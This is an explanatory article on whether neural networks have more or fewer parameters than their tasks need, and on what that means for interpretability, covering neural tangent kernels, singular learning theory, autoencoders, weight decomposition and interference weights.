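Agreement about near neighbours also depends on how near they are. With only 1,024 pairs, the ten nearest are the closest 1%, and some have little in common with the original. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) searched among 15 million pairs instead, and the overlap for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when the comparison always used the closest 1%. The models therefore agreed on broad categories but not on finer distinctions. Newer,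 stronger language models also no longer showed a clear increase in agreement.

Language models' representations also match better on broad differences between sentences than on fine ones. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared how 16 models rank the distances between sentences. The average correlation between models was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but only about 0.10 when they compared each sentence with its closest 0.5%. They didn't test whether this gap narrows as models grow.

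## What does the choice of framing change?

Researchers who assume that a network has more parameters than its task needs use different mathematics from those who assume it has too few. They also look for explanations in different parts of the network, and can hope for shorter explanations.

### The theory of very wide networks

The best-known theory of networks with ample room describes what happens as every layer becomes infinitely wide. Its central object is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). For two inputs x and x′, the kernel is

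Θ(x, x′) = Σₚ ∂f(x)/∂θₚ · ∂f(x′)/∂θₚ

where f is the network's output and the sum covers all its parameters θₚ. It measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output for x. If gradient descent minimises half the summed squared error, the chain rule gives

df(x)/dt = Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) · (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

for training inputs xᵢ with correct answers yᵢ.

In an ordinary network, the kernel changes during training, which makes this equation hard to solve. Jacot and colleagues proved that, with their way of scaling the layers, the kernel of an infinitely wide network stays constant and can be calculated before training. The equation is then linear, and the training error splits into independent components. After time t, a component with eigenvalue λ has shrunk to e^(−λt) of its original size. At t = 5, a component with λ = 1 is down to 0.7%, while one with λ = 0.01 is still at 95%. Components with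 large eigenvalues shrink fastest, which is a reason to stop training early if the slow ones are mostly noise.

If the output starts at zero and training runs to the end, the network's prediction is

f(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ y

where X is the list of training inputs and y the list of answers. This is the smallest-norm fit from linear regression, with the kernel in place of dot products between inputs. Jacot and colleagues also proved that, for distinct inputs on a sphere and most activation functions, the inverse exists. The network can then fit any labels exactly, so it is over-parameterised relative to its data in the strongest sense.

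The theory gains this simplicity by leaving out most of what happens inside the network. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes learning in this limit as combining a fixed set of features defined at initialisation. The scaling explains why the features hardly move. Each layer divides its neurons' contributions by the square root of their number, so with 10,000 neurons each contribution is divided by 100. If every activation moves by just 0.01 in a helpful direction, the output changes by

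10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

With 100 neurons, each activation would have to move by 0.1 to have the same effect.

Width makes it possible for a network to learn with fixed features, though it doesn't force the network to do so. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) worked out which ways of scaling a network let it learn features at infinite width. If the last layer divides by the number of neurons instead of the square root of that number, and the learning rate grows to compensate, each activation has to change by about 1 however many neurons there are.

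Theorists disagree about how much this limitation matters. The *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) conclude that a limit without feature learning "cannot be the crux of deep learning". *Infinite Width Models That Work* (2024) argues that an infinitely wide layer already contains every feature the network could have learned, so the last layer only has to pick out the useful ones. It also describes an infinite-width model with Adam-like training that closes the performance gap with finite networks. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that one can define features that evolve in this limit. Experiments don't settle the question either. In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019), fully connected networks generally did better with nearly fixed features, but convolutional ones did not.

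The reply about picking out useful features fails when a layer has too few dimensions. Suppose an input has 100 independent properties with equal variance, and the task needs ten of them. If a layer has ten dimensions in fixed random directions, a linear readout can recover, on average, only 10% of the variance of each property. If the directions are trained, it can recover all ten properties the task needs. With 100 dimensions, random directions preserve all the information unless they happen to be linearly dependent, so training them adds nothing.

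A theory of small networks therefore has to explain which features they represent. In the toy models of Liu and colleagues, for instance, networks under weak superposition kept the most common features and dropped the rest. A fixed kernel can't describe this selection, and classical statistics doesn't either, although *Current Neural Networks Are Not Overparametrized* (2025) expects classical statistical concepts to apply to today's models. In a model like Llama-3-8B, which has far more data than parameters, bias should matter much more than variance, but the size of the bias depends on which features the network learns.

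### Counting effective parameters

A network can also be less flexible than its number of parameters suggests. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introduction to singular learning theory, even claims that "overparametrized" models aren't really over-parameterised.

Singular learning theory counts parameters by how quickly the set of good solutions shrinks as we demand a lower loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, and ignoring logarithmic factors,

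V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

In an ordinary model with d parameters that all matter independently, the good settings form a d-dimensional ellipsoid whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = d/2. By analogy, any model has an effective parameter count of 2λ.

For example, take a network that computes w₁w₂x when the correct answer is always zero. Its loss is proportional to w₁²w₂², which is zero whenever either parameter is zero. Compare this with an ordinary two-parameter loss, w₁² + w₂², when both parameters lie between −1 and 1:

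| Loss | Settings with loss below 10⁻⁴ | Settings with loss below 10⁻⁶ | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 0.0079% | 0.000079% | 100-fold |
| w₁²w₂² | 5.6% | 0.79% | 7-fold |

With one ordinary parameter, the reduction would be 10-fold. This network's reduction is 7-fold and approaches 10-fold as the limit on the loss gets smaller, so the network has two parameters but only one effective parameter.

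Curvature-based measures can be wrong about this. At w₁ = w₂ = 0, the curvature of w₁²w₂² is zero in every direction, so the effective dimensionality used to explain flat solutions would also be zero. This is one reason to doubt that flatness fully explains generalisation.

A network with a low effective parameter count can have more parameters than data points and still be less flexible than its size suggests. The low count doesn't show that the network is large enough for its task, because it describes the solutions near one minimum, not what a larger network could learn. It also doesn't show that a smaller network could have found the same solution.

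### Neurons, dictionaries or weights

Someone who thinks a network has enough neurons for its features would naturally try to explain it neuron by neuron, while someone who thinks it has too few dimensions would expect neurons to mix features and try to separate them with a sparse autoencoder. If a trained network is a noisy simulation of a larger one, as Elhage and colleagues suggest, the autoencoder's dictionary of learned features should recover the larger network's neurons.

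Network size is a poor basis for this choice, since a network that is too small can still have legible neurons. A dictionary can also fail even when every feature is a simple direction. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* describes a hypothetical model that represents 1,000 animals in a space whose 50 dimensions correspond to attributes such as size and furriness. Some parts of the model look up facts about elephants, while others use size, for houses as well as animals.

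We can write the activations as a sum of animals or as a sum of attributes, but adding both sums would count everything twice. A dictionary of animals gives any part of the model that reads size a thousand small connections, while a dictionary of attributes requires fifty connections to look up a fact about elephants. One reader objected that the attributes must be the real features because the animals are only combinations of them. Bushnaq replied that the model has machinery for particular combinations, and that this machinery would be very hard to recognise in a diagram built from attributes.

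Bushnaq's proposed solution is to split up the weights first and then see which directions each piece reads and writes. Bushnaq and colleagues did this in May 2026 for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece reads one direction, v, and writes to another, u. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the directions can overlap. A second network estimates which pieces the model needs for each token. The model's output then has to stay about the same when any combination of the other pieces is removed, even one chosen to do the most damage. The method found about 10,000 pieces in use across the model, with an average of 205 needed for each token.

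This number stayed about the same when the researchers varied the number of available pieces eightfold. But transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to imitate a layer's computation, split their features into narrower ones as the dictionary grew. We therefore can't use the number of features in a transcoder to infer how many the model has, which we would need to know to judge whether the model has enough room for them.

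Weight decomposition can also find computations spread across several attention heads. In this model, one pair of pieces directs attention to recent tokens in several heads of the same layer, and removing the pair's contribution weakens that attention in all of them.

### What the reconstruction loses

The usual score, "loss recovered", can greatly understate the damage done by replacing a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction. It compares that damage with the damage from setting all the activations to zero. In a hypothetical example from a reply to Bushnaq, a model's loss rises from 2 nats to 3 with the autoencoder and to 13 with zeros, so the score is (13 − 3)/(13 − 2), or 91%. But by the refitted Chinchilla formula, reaching a loss of 3 nats takes only about 1/40,000 of the training computation needed to reach 2.

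Bushnaq estimated that inserting one autoencoder usually makes a model only as good as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computation. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues knew of only one other published result on this scale, which was 10% for an autoencoder with 16 million features in a single layer of GPT-4. They measured their own decomposition by finding the point in the original training run at which the model had the same loss:

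| Pieces used for each token | Loss | Training computation recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important pieces, with the others weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with some estimated importance | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

These figures cover every layer of a small model, so they aren't directly comparable with the one for GPT-4. The decomposition also remains fragile. When supposedly unimportant pieces were removed in the most damaging way a 20-step search could find, the model's predictions differed from the original's by 0.83 nats, and with a 160-step search the difference was 25 nats.

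Other common tests of autoencoders can be too easy. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values.

Neurons have no reconstruction error because they are part of the model. That seems a good reason to start with them in feed-forward layers. Dictionaries and weight decomposition are more useful in the residual stream and the attention layers, where coordinates may not mean anything individually.

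### Connections that are only interference

Even if every feature is known, a shortage of dimensions can make the connections between features misleading. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call this a central issue in moving from explaining single examples to explaining a whole model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) studies such connections in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters.

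They calculated the direct effect of every token and feature on every other part of the model, and called these effects virtual weights. For example, the model's vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, so there are about 16.8 million virtual weights from an input token to a possible next token. All of them come from the roughly 2.1 million parameters in two matrices, which are connected by a 256-dimensional residual stream. Training can't set each virtual weight separately, so improving one changes others. In total, the model's 2.9 million parameters produce about 331 million virtual weights.

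Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that acts on a single possible next token,

effectiveness = ½w² · E[s² p(1 − p)]

where s is the strength of the input, p is the probability the model gives that token and E is the average over the training text. Suppose that w and s are both 1. If the token has a probability of one half, the weight's effectiveness is 0.125 nats, but if the probability is one in a million, it is only 0.0000005. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if it promotes a token that the rest of the model has ruled out.

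A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when it is removed, so a harmful weight has a negative score. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to a next token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight is harmful whenever it has any effect, but its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN".

Turner and colleagues then removed the least effective virtual weights and measured the loss on new text:

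| Virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

The 30% of virtual weights that remain still number about 99 million, 34 times the number of parameters in the original model, so this doesn't mean that the transformer had 70% more parameters than it needed. When the researchers kept only 1%, roughly the original number, performance fell sharply. The model was also far too small to store its training data. At its final training loss, the 98 million training tokens contained about 45 times as much unpredictable information as the model could hold at 3.6 bits per parameter.

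Removing interference didn't make the model simple. In a random sample, about 48% of virtual weights were helpful on average, although many were only slightly so. The most helpful 2.4% of all weights accounted for 90% of the total helpfulness, but reaching 99% took 13.6%, or about 45 million weights. The researchers suspect a different set of features would give a shorter description, but they don't expect a better way of scoring the weights to help much.

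### How long would a complete explanation be?

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters stores 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, when full. A complete description of its contents would have to be about that long. A model that can store B bits has 2^B distinguishable states, but fewer than 2^(B−20) descriptions are more than 20 bits shorter than B bits. Fewer than one state in a million can therefore have a description that short.

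An account in English would be even longer, because English is repetitive. The 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model compressed Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, so 3.6 gigabytes of information would fill about 43 gigabytes of similar prose. At six bytes per word, that is about 7 billion words, which would take about 165 years to read at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day.

The true figure could be lower. At 2 bits per parameter, which is closer to the measured capacity for facts, the model would hold 2 gigabytes, or less if it had spare capacity. The rule for addition modulo 59, which the small network learned, fits in one sentence.

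For someone who already has a model's training data, the training code and the random numbers it used are also a very short description of the model. That description is enough to reproduce the model but explains almost nothing about how it works. An explanation has to use terms its readers understand, which may make it longer.

*Making sense of parameter space decomposition* concludes that because language models can store so much, researchers will have to scale up the scientific method dramatically, and it presents automatic decomposition as one way to do so. Another option is to explain only the most common behaviour. If skills follow the power law suggested by Chinchilla's scaling exponent, the thousand most common would cover 92% of uses. An account of those skills could be short, but it would leave out most of what the model had stored.

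An account of one prediction can be even shorter. Bushnaq and colleagues studied how their 67-million-parameter model continues "The princess lost" with "her" (probability 0.586), and found 150 pieces of the model that matter for this prediction. Listing those pieces and which of the three tokens each one acts on takes about 280 bytes. Describing everything they contain could take about 190 kilobytes, if every piece of the model holds an equal share of its capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter.

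An account can also be too short. Six of the pieces are enough to give "her" a probability of 0.895, and they provide a simple explanation in which one path carries the princess's gender forward and another responds to "lost", which a pronoun often follows. But the six don't include the pieces that suppress competing predictions. With only those six protected, the researchers could reduce the probability to less than 0.0005 by removing a damaging combination of the others.
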